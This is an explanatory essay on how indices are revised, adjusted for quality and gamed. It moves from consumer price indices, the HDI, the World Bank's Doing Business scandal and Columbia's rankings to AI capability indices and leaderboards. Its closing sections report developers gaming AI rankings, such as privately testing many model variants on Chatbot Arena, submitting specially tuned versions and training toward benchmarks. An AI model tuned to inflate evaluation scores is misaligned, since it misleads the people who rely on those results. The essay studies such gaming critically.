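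Fox and his colleagues looked for what predicts the drift that remains after splicing. Neither sales promotions nor seasonal prices mattered much with 25-month windows. The best predictor was product turnover. Drift over the eight years was about 0.17 points larger for each additional percentage point of a category's spending that went on products nobody in the data had bought the year before. Turnover accounted for 88% of what the regression explained, but the regression explained only 13% of the differences between categories, so most of the remaining drift has causes that the study didn't identify.

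### The HDI's approach

UNDP, by contrast, recalculates past values of the Human Development Index for each new report, using the latest data and the current formula. It also warns readers that values and ranks aren't comparable with those in earlier editions and refers them to a table of trends based on consistent data.

India shows why the warning is necessary. UNDP's 2023/24 report put India's HDI for 2022 at 0.644 and ranked the country 134th. The 2025 report revised the 2022 value to 0.676 and the rank to 133rd, partly because newer population estimates had raised the figure for India's life expectancy. For 2023, it gave India a value of 0.685 and ranked it 130th. Comparing the headline figures of the two reports gives a gain of 0.041 and four places in one year, but on consistent data the gain was 0.009 and three places.

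UNDP can revise past HDI values without much harm because few payments depend on a country's exact HDI, and people use the index mainly to compare countries and follow long trends. For those purposes, old errors are more harmful than changing numbers. If UNDP had never revised them, Portugal's 1975 value would still be below Venezuela's. The revisions do cause problems for readers who still use an old report or don't notice the warning.

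### The ECI's past also changes

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is more like a multilateral price index than a chained one. Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks together, so each AI model gets a single capability value, just as GEKS gives each month a single price level. If model A is 5 points ahead of B and B is 3 points ahead of C, then A is 8 points ahead of C, whichever benchmarks they were tested on. New data can change the values of older models, just as it can change past price levels in GEKS.

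The changes appear in score tables that Epoch AI attached to its analyses. The December figures below come from its study of whether progress had sped up, the May figures from its comparison of open and closed models, and the July figures from its analysis of how long each model had led the index.

| Model | December 2025 | Late May 2026 | Early July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | | 159.35 | 161.29 |
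| Gemini 3.1 Pro | | 156.63 | 155.07 |
| GPT-5.4 | | 156.13 | 156.22 |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.03 | 153.72 | 153.75 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.99 | 153.45 | 153.43 |
| o3 | 146.76 | 147.27 | 147.10 |

Google's Gemini 3 Pro was almost 2 points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in December but slightly behind it by May. Between May and July, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 1.6 points and fell behind four models it had led, including GPT-5.4.

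One of these revisions reversed a lead that had been reported in the news. In June 2026, the news site ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken first place with a score of 161, one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro, and that this was Anthropic's first lead in over a year. By early July, GPT-5.5 Pro had 161.29 and Claude Fable 5 had 161.00. Epoch AI's history of the top spot, which Epoch warns is retrospective, uses the July scores, so it shows GPT-5.5 Pro as the current leader and no longer includes Claude Fable 5's lead. The 90% intervals for the two models overlapped almost completely, so neither lead was strong evidence that one model was more capable than the other.

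The tables don't separate the possible causes. Epoch may have added results for the models themselves, added benchmarks, or changed the method. The number of benchmarks in the ECI did grow, from 39 when Epoch AI published an early guide to interpreting the scores to more than 50 by its July analysis.

Most revisions are small, however. Between May and July, the scores of most models released before 2026 changed by less than half a point. When Epoch AI refitted the index after adding models from before 2023, the largest change in rank was Claude 3 Haiku's fall from 97th to 102nd. Large revisions seem to affect mainly new models, which have few results at first and are the ones people most want to compare.

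Part of the movement could come from the scale. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so new evidence about either of them changes the scores of all the other models. Suppose a refit makes the underlying distance between these two anchors 5% smaller and changes nothing else. A model at 140 would rise to 140.5, but a model at 161 would rise to 162.6 because it is further from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Such a change therefore affects the leading models more as they move further above the anchors. Epoch AI says it may revisit the anchors. Moving the upper one to a newer model would reduce the problem at the top of the scale, but it could change every published number.

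### What linking each version would do

Epoch could avoid revisions by freezing old scores and linking each new set of benchmarks to the last one, but the index could then drift considerably. Suppose AI companies tune their models to the current benchmarks, which raises scores by 2 points without making the models more capable. Epoch then introduces a new set of benchmarks that nobody has tuned for yet, and links it by adding a constant to the new scores so that current models keep the same average. That constant includes the 2 points, so every later model gets them too, even if nobody tuned it. Companies then tune to the new set, the next link adds another 2 points, and after five links scores are 10 points too high.

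A builder could detect drift with a capability version of the circularity test. An AI model with saved weights doesn't change, so it corresponds to a basket whose prices have all returned to their starting values. If the builder runs such a model on the newest benchmarks and its linked score is 10 points higher than when it came out, the series has drifted. If the new tests are so hard that the old model scores near zero, this doesn't work, and the builder has to check two or three versions at a time.

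A joint fit handles tuning better because a few inflated scores are only part of the evidence about a model. But if nearly all models do unusually well on the benchmarks of their time, the fit will make those benchmarks look easier than they are and newer ones relatively harder, so later models will again appear too capable.

The joint fit still relies on chains of comparisons. In an early ECI table, Epoch AI lists Meta's Llama 2-7B with 17% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and GPT-5 with 91% on a much harder set of competition problems. The original GPT-4 took both tests, but it scored 92% on the first and 1% on the second. Scores so close to the ends of the range are weak evidence of how much the two tests differ in difficulty, so the comparison between Llama 2-7B and GPT-5 depends on other benchmarks and models in between. The finding about product turnover seems most relevant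 here, because the faster benchmarks come and go, the more a comparison over several years depends on such intermediate steps.

The coffee index drifted because shoppers stocked up during the sale, which reduced coffee's share of spending the following month. Benchmark scores don't affect an index's weights in this way, since a high coding score in June doesn't reduce the weight of coding in July. An AI capability index therefore has no reason to fall by 11% every time a score goes up and comes back down, and we can't use the −16% from British shopping to estimate how much it would drift. The closest equivalent is builders' tendency to remove benchmarks once models do well on them, which means that scores do influence which components stay in the index. But this happens over months or years, and a builder who keeps the old results in a joint fit loses much less information than one who deletes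 them.

### Keeping the old vintages

For a capability index, revising past values seems clearly better than splicing. Payments such as pensions aren't tied to the ECI, and researchers use it to study long trends, for which consistent data matter most. But publishers who revise an index should keep its vintages, which are the values as they stood on each publication date.

Mixing scores from different vintages of an index can show progress that didn't happen. In the early table, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 142.50 at a setting that allowed 32,000 tokens of reasoning. In July 2026 the same setting had a score of 146.85, although the model hadn't changed. The difference of 4.35 points equals almost four months of progress at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the leading models. Epoch originally scored each setting of a model separately and later gave all of a model's settings the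 same score, which probably explains much of the increase.

Changes in method can also affect how certain a score appears. The 90% interval for OpenAI's o3 was 8.6 points wide in July but only 3.2 points wide in the later table that accompanies the trend estimate, while the score itself moved by 0.04. The interval probably narrowed because Epoch had switched from estimating uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the benchmark scores to using the present Bayesian model. Someone who has only the later table might think o3's score had always been estimated this precisely.

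Old vintages are also the only way to find out how reliable first estimates are. Wolff and colleagues used UNDP's old reports to estimate data error in the HDI. With a complete set of ECI vintages, Epoch could make a similar estimate and tell readers how far a new model's score typically moves in its first six months. Forecasters need old vintages too. GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, scored 159.35 in the May table and 161.29 in the July table. If someone predicted in May that the top score would pass 160 by July, the July table would make it look as if the score had already passed 160 when they made the prediction.

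The tables attached to Epoch's analyses serve as a partial archive, but they appear at irregular intervals and some come from special versions of the fit. A dated file for every refit would be better. It should contain the scores and intervals, the benchmark results used, the list of benchmarks and the code, so that others can work out whether new data or a new method changed a model's score. The index could then show each model's first published score alongside its current one. Anyone who writes an ECI threshold into a contract or a forecast could also name the vintage it refers to.

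## How are new or improved products compared with those they replace?

The methods in the last two sections continue a price index as products enter and leave the market, but they mostly don't account for whether the new products are better. If a shop replaces a $400 laptop with a $600 one that is four times as fast, the statistical office has to decide how much of the extra $200 pays for speed and how much is inflation. Builders of capability indices face a similar question when a harder benchmark replaces an old one and the same models score lower.

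### One laptop, several answers

In this invented market, laptop D replaces laptop A during the year:

| Laptop | Speed score | January price | December price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | $400 | |
| B | 200 | $600 | $600 |
| C | 400 | $900 | $900 |
| D | 400 | | $600 |

Comparing D directly with A gives a price rise of 50%, which counts anything buyers pay for the extra speed as inflation. The IMF's *Temporarily and Permanently Missing Prices and Quality Change* describes the alternatives.

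The matched-model method uses only products on sale in both months. B and C cost the same as before, so the index doesn't move. This assumes that D's arrival didn't change what buyers get for their money.

The overlap method needs a month when the shop sells both A and D. Suppose that month is June, when A costs $400 and D costs $600. The office treats the whole price ratio of 1.5 as a difference in quality, follows A's price up to June and D's afterwards, and again finds no change. This assumes that A and D were equally good value in June. The IMF warns that products near the end of their life often have unusual prices. If the shop had cut A to $320 in June to clear its stock, the overlap method would have recorded a 20% fall.

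Hedonic regression estimates how much buyers pay for a product's features. In January, each doubling of speed raises the price by half, so a laptop with a score of 400 costs $900. D is that fast and costs $600, which makes it 33% cheaper after adjusting for quality. Statisticians often fit all the prices together:

ln(price) = *a* + *b* × ln(speed) + *d* × December

"December" is 1 for December prices and 0 for January prices, so *d* is the change in the logarithm of price with speed held constant. With the six prices in the table, *d* is −0.10, a fall of about 10%. The fall is smaller than 33% because B and C are still in the December data at their old prices, and C costs 50% more than D for the same speed. Which figure is better depends on whether anyone still buys C.

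The regression also assumes that its features cover everything buyers care about and that price differences reflect quality. The IMF points out that identical products can sell at different prices, for instance because some buyers don't know about a cheaper shop.

A product with no predecessor is even harder to compare. People benefited as soon as zip fasteners replaced buttons, but an index that includes zips only once it has two months of prices misses that first gain. Measuring the gain would require a hypothetical price for zips in the month before they existed, and the IMF considers the tools for estimating such a price impractical.

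### The Boskin Commission

The US Senate's finance committee asked a commission of five economists, chaired by Michael Boskin, how far the consumer price index overstated increases in the cost of living. In 1996, they estimated the bias at 1.1 percentage points a year, with a range of 0.8 to 1.6, and attributed 0.6 points of it to new products and quality change. Many government payments rise with the index. The commission calculated that the bias would add $1.07 trillion to the national debt between 1997 and 2008, according to Robert Gordon, one of its members.

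The estimate for quality was the easiest part to criticize. The commission had no research budget, so it had to rely on other people's studies and its own judgement. Boskin and his colleagues replied to critics that they saw no reason to change the total of 1.1 points.

Gordon later reduced the 0.6 points to 0.4 in *The Boskin Commission Report*, a 2006 retrospective, because his research on clothing and rents had found that the index understated inflation for much of the twentieth century. Other corrections outweighed this reduction and raised his total to between 1.2 and 1.3 points. He also thought the commission had given too little value to new products and longer lives.

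Official practice changed fairly quickly. *The BLS Response to the Boskin Commission Report* (Greenlees 2006) describes the Bureau of Labor Statistics' changes between 1996 and 2002, including wider use of hedonic regression and a chained index that allows for people switching between products. It is less clear how much bias remained. For GAO's *Consumer Price Index*, a 2000 report to Congress, four former commissioners estimated it at 0.73 to 0.9 points and attributed most of it to new products and quality. Gordon's estimate was about 0.65 points in 2000 and 0.8 in 2006, or at least 1.0 if he counted new products and longevity properly. It seems unsurprising that these estimates kept changing, since sales data show when people switch to a cheaper brand but not what a new kind of product is worth to them.

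### Processors whose list prices stopped falling

Computers are the classic case for hedonic regression because their quality changes quickly. In *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) studied Intel's desktop processors from 2000 to 2013. At the start of that period, Intel cut the list price of every new processor within a year of launch. It did so for about 60% of those launched in 2004–2009 and only about 20% of later ones.

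The official producer price index works like the matched-model method, so it recorded little decline once the prices of existing processors stopped changing. Between 2009 and 2013 it fell by 6% a year, while the economists' preferred hedonic index fell by 42% a year. After four years at those rates, a processor of a given performance would cost 78% of its original price by the first index and 11% by the second.

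Byrne and his colleagues couldn't tell whether Intel had stopped cutting prices or was giving large customers discounts that its list didn't show. Either would distort a regression that includes old processors at list price, just as C distorts the one in the laptop example, so they used only each processor's first four quarterly prices. In the laptop example, if A, B and C are treated as new in January, using only launch prices raises the estimated price fall from 10% to 33%.

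The choice of features mattered just as much. Until about 2004, clock speed was a good guide to performance. Then overheating stopped clock speeds from rising, and Intel improved its processors in other ways. A regression on technical features showed much smaller price declines after 2004, even though the features included the number of cores. The preferred index instead used measured performance on standard tasks.

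### Joining the SPEC suites

Those performance scores came from SPEC, a non-profit organisation whose members include computer makers and universities. For its current suite, SPEC divides the time a reference machine takes to run a program by the time the tested machine takes (SPEC, 2024). The reference machine takes 1,775 seconds to run one of the programs, so a machine that takes 354 seconds scores about 5 on it. The overall score is the geometric mean of the scores on all the programs, as Fleming and Wallace recommended.

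SPEC replaces its suites every few years and warns that "in general scores across suites cannot be converted", but people convert them anyway. *The SPEC Benchmarks*, a personal website, gives formulas for converting scores between several successive suites and lists problems with such comparisons. Byrne and colleagues joined scores from 1990 to 2013 into one series for a chart. By their figures, performance rose by 60% a year in the 1990s, 41% a year from 2000 to 2004 and 29% a year after that, or roughly 4,300-fold in total.

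The usual way to link an old test suite to a new one is the overlap method, which uses a processor scored on both. If that processor scores 1,500 on the old suite and 15 on the new one, a newer processor that scores 30 on the new suite gets 3,000 on the old scale. Running times have a natural zero, so multiplying scores based on them makes more sense than multiplying percentages of tasks solved. But the method assumes that the newer processor is also twice as fast on the old programs. If the new suite needs more memory and the newer processor's main advantage is memory, 3,000 is too high.

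Byrne and colleagues built their price index without converting scores between benchmark suites. Each regression covered only two neighbouring years and used the same suite for both. They used the older suite for comparisons up to 2005–2006 and the newer one from 2006–2007 onward, then spliced the resulting price changes together. An AI price index could do the same when its benchmarks change, but a capability index can't, because the scores are its result and not just an input.

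Users can also choose a replacement benchmark by how well it tracks their own work. *FAQ HEP SPEC 06*, from the scientific computing infrastructure EGI, describes how physicists replaced an obsolete SPEC measure with one designed to match the speed of their own programs to within 5%.

### New versions of a benchmark

AI benchmarks change in several ways, as the repeated changes to the Artificial Analysis index showed. A benchmark may gain harder tasks, corrections to faulty answers, a new grader, or a new harness, which is the software that gives a model its tasks and tools.

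Corrections are the easiest case. Suppose 10 of a test's 200 questions have wrong official answers, and a model gets 171 of the other 190 right and none of the faulty ones. Its score rises from 85.5% to 90% when the tester drops the faulty questions. If the tester has kept every model's answers, it can rescore them all without rerunning the models. This applies the matched-model method to questions. A new grader can also score the same stored answers, which separates the effect of the grader from any change in the models.

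A new harness requires new runs, because it can change what a model does. Running the same models with both harnesses applies the overlap method. As with linked versions of an index, this assumes that later models gain as much from the change as the models run with both harnesses did. The assumption fails if a developer has trained a newer model with tools like those in the new harness. Companies that have tuned their models to the old version of a benchmark also distort the link, as the clearance sale did with the laptops.

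If nobody has tested the same model on both versions, a builder could try to predict difficulty from features of the tasks, which corresponds to hedonic regression. Suppose old tasks that take people 1 hour have a difficulty of 140 on a scale like that of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and difficulty rises by 5 points each time the human time doubles. Tasks that take 8 hours would then have a predicted difficulty of 155. A model that solves half of them would have a capability of 155, even if nobody had tested it on the old tasks.

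This assumes that human time will keep predicting difficulty for AI models. That assumption could fail, as it did for clock speed. If the new tasks are also hard because their instructions are vague, their true difficulty might be 160, and the formula would understate every model's capability by 5 points.

More detailed descriptions might help. *Hedonic Prices and Quality Adjusted Price Indices Powered by AI* (Bajari, Cen and colleagues, 2023) used text and images to predict the prices of clothes on Amazon, and explained 80% to 90% of the variation in price among products not used to fit the model. A similar system could read benchmark tasks and predict how hard they are. But good predictions for more tasks of the same kind wouldn't prove that it could judge a new kind, so an index builder should still run at least a few models on both the old and new versions of a benchmark.

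### What it costs to reach a benchmark score

Economists and AI researchers have also begun to build price indices for AI itself. Most track the price of the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, summarise Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of reaching a given score fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The estimate uses five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games.

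In their best-known example, the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a science test, fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in just under 18 months, or about 80-fold a year, much faster than the average. Prices fall 75-fold a year when a score has just been reached, but only 4.7-fold a year after two years. An average of these rates therefore depends on how many recently reached scores it includes. Each series also starts when the first model reaches the score, so it leaves out the gain from being able to do the task at all, just as a price index that starts with the second month of zips leaves out the gain from their introduction.

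*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds something closer to an official price index. It fits a capability scale to 4,605 benchmark scores, then runs a regression like the one for laptops, with capability in place of speed and list prices per token (a short piece of text) in place of laptop prices. From January 2025 to July 2026, the matched-model index fell by 7% a year and the main hedonic index by 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. The average price of the models on sale rose a little, so the hedonic index's whole decline came from better models. Half of that decline came in two months, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data.

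Zhu's first version found a faster decline, about 52% a year, because it included August 2026, the only month whose prices came from live web pages instead of archived ones. Models with prices in both July and August showed a median price change of zero, so the apparent fall came from the change of source, and he removed the month. A new harness can similarly change a benchmark score.

A 13-fold decline is a fall of 92% a year, far more than 40%, but the two estimates measure different things. Epoch tracks the lowest cost of answering a question, which includes the effect of how many tokens a model uses, while Zhu averages the price per token across the models on sale. He also tried to measure the price per completed task and couldn't establish a fall, but this isn't evidence against Epoch's result, because his token counts came from a single measurement in summer 2026 and his data covered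 only 14 of the 87 models in Epoch's series of cheapest models. Someone who wants to know when a particular task will become affordable should use a series like Epoch's, while a statistician adjusting all spending on AI for inflation needs something more like Zhu's, preferably weighted by spending.

Official figures probably miss most of the decline by either measure. Zhu notes that the US consumer price index tracks software prices using matched models without hedonic adjustment, and Brookings' *Counting AI* notes that statistical agencies often use generic software price indices for AI.

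### Equal on which test?

Each of these estimates needs a definition of "equally good". Suppose an old model costs $1 a task and scores 70% on both a mathematics benchmark and a coding benchmark. A new model costs 10 cents a task and also scores 70% on mathematics, but it scores only 50% on coding. The cheapest new model that matches the old one on coding costs 50 cents a task. The price of equal quality has fallen by 90% on the mathematics benchmark and by 50% on the coding benchmark. Both results are correct, because the new models improved more for one use than for the other.

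Actual estimates differ at least as much. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) puts the decline at five- to tenfold a year. It also cites a study that found the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on the benchmark MATH 500 and 3.23-fold on AIME 2024. Both benchmarks consist of mathematics problems, so naming the subject isn't enough to define equal quality.

Combining many benchmarks into one capability scale doesn't remove the problem, as Zhu found when he tested his own scale. Six of the benchmarks that connect older and newer models behaved differently for models released in different years, possibly because their questions had leaked into training data. Leaving out these six hardly changed the order of the models (the rank correlation was 0.998), but it lowered the estimated price decline from 59% to 32% a year when he treated the capability estimates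 as exact. With his main method, which allows for uncertainty in those estimates, the figure fell from 40% to 29%, and that change could be due to chance.

The estimated price decline can change even if the ranking of models doesn't, because the regression uses the distances between models. A model one standard deviation more capable than another typically cost 2.7 times as much when all the benchmarks were included, but only 1.6 times as much without the six. The models on sale improved by about the same number of standard deviations either way, but without the six, each standard deviation corresponded to a smaller price difference.

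A robustness analysis that recorded only ranks would not have shown this. If Epoch AI wants economists to use its capability index for quality adjustment, it should also publish how much the gaps between models change when it leaves out groups of benchmarks, especially the older benchmarks that connect early models to recent ones.

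## What happens when a ranking starts to matter to those it ranks?

The problems in the previous sections would arise even if nobody cared about the results. But governments, universities and AI companies do care, and they can often influence the data that an index uses, and sometimes the people who publish the index.

### Campbell and Goodhart

The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in the 1970s that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor. One of his examples was school tests. Scores are a good guide to what pupils know when teachers aim at general competence, but they become a poorer guide, and the teaching gets worse, once high scores are the goal.

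Discussing monetary policy in 1975, Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, wrote that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, is a later paraphrase. Goodhart's wording is more useful here because it concerns the link between two things, such as a benchmark score and an AI model's usefulness at work. The score may predict usefulness until developers start training for the benchmark.

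Suppose an index counts the days it takes to get a building permit, and a government wants a better rank. It has four options:

- **Real improvement:** it hires more inspectors, and builders wait less.
- **Improvement only on what is measured:** it speeds up permits for the one type of building that the index asks about.
- **False reporting:** it gets the people who supply the data to give lower numbers.
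- **Pressure on the publisher:** it asks the publisher to change the result.

### How Doing Business worked

The World Bank's Doing Business index, the simple average of ranks mentioned earlier, had grown considerably by 2019. It ranked 190 countries on 41 indicators in ten areas, using about 490,000 data points a year, according to the Bank's internal audit, *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020). A team of about 60 sent questionnaires to experts in each country, scored the answers, circulated a draft within the Bank and published the report.

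The experts were mostly lawyers, consultants and officials. They described what the rules required of a hypothetical, fully compliant firm, not what real firms experienced.

Governments took the index seriously. Rwanda set up a unit to improve its score, and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, ordered faster reforms to raise his country's rank. *The Data Manipulation Scandal*, an article from the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, reports that the Bank counted 3,800 reforms in areas the index covered and used the index to set conditions or targets for $15 billion of loans.

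Some of these reforms were probably real improvements. Morck and Shou (2018), in *On the Integrity of the “Ease of Doing Business” Indicators*, mention Rwandan plans to cut delays at customs and in getting electricity, and see national pride as a useful force for reform. But Sandefur and Wadhwa, in *Why the World Bank Should Ditch the "Doing Business" Rankings*, point out that better scores did not reliably predict better answers in the Bank's own survey of firms. We would expect this if governments changed rules only on paper, but it doesn't prove they were gaming the index, since firms may take years to notice a reform.

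The index also measured the burdens of regulation but few of its benefits, so a country could gain points by cutting taxes that paid for useful services. Ravallion had warned in 2011 that such indices could distort development policy.

### Chile's changing rank

In January 2018, Paul Romer, then the Bank's chief economist, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the political motives of Bank staff might have tainted the index, and he apologised to Chile. The article, which the Oakland Institute reposted as *How World Bank Unfairly Influenced Its Own Competitiveness Rankings*, says Chile's rank had moved between 25th and 57th since 2006, falling under the socialist president Michelle Bachelet and rising under the conservative Sebastián Piñera.

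Four days later, Romer wrote that he had not meant to allege manipulation and had seen no sign of it. He resigned the following week.

Sandefur and Wadhwa recalculated the rankings for 2006 to 2018 with a fixed set of countries and indicators, and published their data and code. Chile's rank then swung much less. Most other countries had a much smaller gap than Chile between their published and recalculated ranks. Sandefur and Wadhwa considered a political plot unlikely, but they also concluded that the published ranks weren't credible.

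Augusto López-Claros, who had run the index, accepted that new methods explained part of Chile's decline. But he pointed out in Mother Jones' *Lopez-Claros Replies to Charges of Gaming World Bank Rankings* (2018) that Chile had made only two reforms in four years, while Mexico had made eight and Colombia six. He called the charge that his team had targeted Chile "wholly without merit". Shanta Devarajan, the director who oversaw the index, wrote in a reply published by the Center for Global Development that the new methods followed an outside review in 2013 and wide consultation.

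The Bank then commissioned Morck and Shou to audit the data for Chile and twelve other economies. They compared the original questionnaires with the database, recalculated Chile's scores and found no manipulation. They also measured how far new methods alone had changed the overall scores, which run from 0 to 100:

| Edition | Effect on Chile | Effect on the average country |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | −1.0 | −0.9 |
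| 2016 | −1.0 | −1.1 |
| 2017 | −0.7 | −0.3 |

In these three editions, the new methods lowered Chile's score only slightly more than they lowered other countries' scores. That counts against the idea of a plot, but it doesn't contradict Sandefur and Wadhwa, who looked at thirteen editions and at ranks, which a few tenths of a point can shift by several places. The overall scores also don't show large changes in the components. New questions about credit lowered Chile's score on that component by 18.8 points, compared with 11.9 for the average country, while new questions about insolvency raised its score on that component by 15.5 points, compared with 4.2.

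In July 2018, the World Bank (2018) announced that an audit had shown all Doing Business staff acted with integrity. The audit covered only the 2015 to 2017 editions, so it didn't support such a broad statement. Staff had already altered China's data in the 2018 edition, published in October 2017.

### The changes for China, Saudi Arabia and Azerbaijan

Members of the Doing Business team reported the altered data to their managers in June 2020. After its own reviews, the Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out how the changes happened. Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021) reviewed 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees for *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*.

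China ranked 78th in the 2017 edition and 85th in the draft of the next one. Its score had risen, but countries with similar scores had improved more. Chinese officials had complained about the ranking for months, and the Bank needed China's support for a capital increase it was negotiating.

On 16 October 2017, the team sent the report to the printer. The next day, aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked the team to calculate China's score with Hong Kong's data included, which would have put China 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's second most senior official, took over on 18 October and rejected the idea for political reasons. The team then considered using only the higher-scoring of the two Chinese cities in the data, but the same rule would have helped other countries too.

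Finally, a few of the team's leaders looked for data points that they could change with some justification and without affecting other countries. One concerned a law on secured loans that was unique to China and on which experts disagreed. They changed this and two others, on starting a business and paying taxes. China's score rose by nearly a point, and the country returned to 78th place.

The problem was that the team had picked the result first, which is hard to detect from outside because each change can look like a reasonable judgement.

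In the draft of the 2020 edition, Jordan had improved the most and Saudi Arabia was second. Simeon Djankov, a founder of the index who by then ran it, told staff to find a way to move Jordan down. When a check confirmed Jordan's data, the staff raised Saudi Arabia's score instead. Djankov also suspected Azerbaijan's government of influencing the experts who supplied the country's data. The team checked and confirmed most of Azerbaijan's reforms, but on his orders still left out three of them, which lowered Azerbaijan's score by nearly two points.

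The Azerbaijan case is less clear than the others. If Djankov was right, ignoring the suspicious data might have made the index more accurate. But the team had no written rule for such cases, so nobody could tell a justified correction from one driven by a personal grudge.

### What is established and what is disputed

The Bank's own reviews established that staff changed data without justification. The internal auditors interviewed fifteen members of the team, nine of whom reported pressure to manipulate data. Eight of those nine said they had done so. The auditors also counted 112 data changes made in three editions after the draft had circulated within the Bank. None of the changes had documented approval from management outside the team, and nine had no properly documented reason.

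Who was responsible is disputed. Machen and colleagues blamed pressure from Kim's aides, "presumably" at his direction, and from Georgieva and Djankov, but found no proof that Kim had ordered improper changes. Kim said that his staff might have misunderstood his wish to be kept informed. Djankov denied any part in revising China's data, but the investigators didn't believe him because emails and building records contradicted his account.

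Georgieva, by then head of the International Monetary Fund, said in an IMF statement (2021) that she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her. Her lawyer complained that nobody had told Georgieva she was a subject of the investigation, Lawder and Shalal reported for Reuters. According to the news site Rappler, Devarajan said that he had never felt pressure to change China's scores and that the investigating lawyers had used only half of what he told them. Joseph Stiglitz, another former chief economist of the Bank, called the report "a hatchet job".

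The IMF's board decided that the evidence "did not conclusively demonstrate" that Georgieva had played an improper role (Crutsinger and Kurtenbach, 2021, *IMF backs head Kristalina Georgieva after report she had ranking data manipulated*). The US Treasury said that the report raised legitimate concerns, but saw no basis for replacing her without more direct evidence. Romer told reporters that Georgieva had "engineered a cover up" when he raised his questions about the index (Malay Mail, 2021). His allegation concerns earlier events, and the investigators' report doesn't settle it.

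The data seem to have been wrong, and managers seem to have wanted a better result for China. It is much less certain that Georgieva intended staff to go beyond what the data allowed. An index can be corrupted without an explicit order, because employees can usually guess which result their managers would like.

### The closure and the successor

In December 2020, the Bank corrected the results. China went back to 85th, Saudi Arabia was no longer the top improver, and Azerbaijan joined the top ten improvers, according to Bloomberg's *World Bank Corrects Country Rankings After Probe of Altered Data*. The World Bank (2020) still planned to publish another edition.

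The Bank also sold advice to governments, including Saudi Arabia's, that wanted to improve their scores. Bloomberg (2021) reported that an outside panel called this "an apparent conflict of interest" in September 2021 and recommended ending the practice. The World Bank (2021) discontinued the index later that month, after receiving the WilmerHale report.

Its successor, Business Ready or B-READY, first appeared in October 2024 and covered 50 economies. It scores each economy from 0 to 100 on its regulations, its public services and how efficiently firms can deal with both in practice. It also scores ten topics, but it does not publish an overall score or rank. Its data come from surveys of firms as well as experts.

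A president has less to campaign on without a single rank. But journalists can average the three scores themselves, and an official can still ask for a higher score on one topic. The three changes that helped China were all to individual data points. The new format also doesn't resolve objections to what the index rewarded. The Bretton Woods Project's *Death of Doing Business report greatly exaggerated* (2021) complained that the Bank was planning a replacement without addressing the old index's bias towards development led by the private sector.

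### Columbia's class sizes

Some university rankings rely on data that the universities supply. Columbia University tied for second in the ranking that the magazine *U.S. News & World Report* published in 2021. In February 2022, Michael Thaddeus, a mathematician at Columbia, compared the university's submission with its public records.

Columbia had reported that 82.5% of its undergraduate classes had fewer than 20 students. Thaddeus estimated from the class directory that the true figure was between 63% and 67%. Columbia had also reported that all its full-time faculty held the highest degree in their field, but he found many who didn't.

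*U.S. News* withdrew Columbia's rank that July. In September, the university admitted that it had used outdated or incorrect methods and published new figures of 57% for small classes and 95% for degrees. The magazine ranked it 18th in its next edition. In 2025, Columbia agreed to pay $9 million to settle a lawsuit by students, while denying wrongdoing.

Columbia declined to submit data for the new edition, so *U.S. News* had to use other sources and estimates for some components. The university's fall from 2nd to 18th therefore doesn't measure how much the false data had helped.

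### Selective testing of AI models

AI developers have found ways to raise their ranking without building a better model. The best-documented case involves Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The site turns the votes into ratings.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that some companies could test many private versions of a model on the site and publish only the rating of the one they chose. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good and each rating has a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high by chance. New votes after the release would gradually correct this, but the company would already have received the publicity.

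The paper also found that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights received about 30% between them. In one experiment, filling 70% of a model's training mix with data from the site raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test built from similar questions.

The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis, replying that every developer could submit models for testing and that it wasn't unfair if some chose to submit more than others. Some of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models appear in the ranking, so they had an interest too, but that doesn't affect the argument about picking the best of many noisy ratings.

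Meta also entered a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation, which reached second place in April 2025. The version the public could download ranked far lower when the site tested it. The site's operators said Meta had not followed their policy as they expected. Meta denied a separate accusation that it had trained its models on benchmark test sets.

Evidence of tuning to ordinary benchmarks is more mixed. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote school mathematics problems to match those in GSM8K, a popular public benchmark. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models showed little difference. Ho and colleagues also found that models had at most a small advantage on benchmarks for which their developers had published results.

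### Private tests and their cost

One defence is to keep the tasks secret. Artificial Analysis runs AutomationBench-AA on 657 tasks that the public can't see. It publishes a smaller sample dataset for AA-Briefcase. The company also runs the tests itself under the same conditions for every model, which removes most of a developer's freedom to choose which results to report.

Keeping test questions secret prevents outsiders from looking for faulty ones or repeating the test. Thaddeus could expose Columbia's figures only because the class directory was public. The questions also can't be kept from a developer whose model runs on its own servers, because anyone testing the model has to send them there. The publisher has to rely on an agreement that the developer won't keep them.

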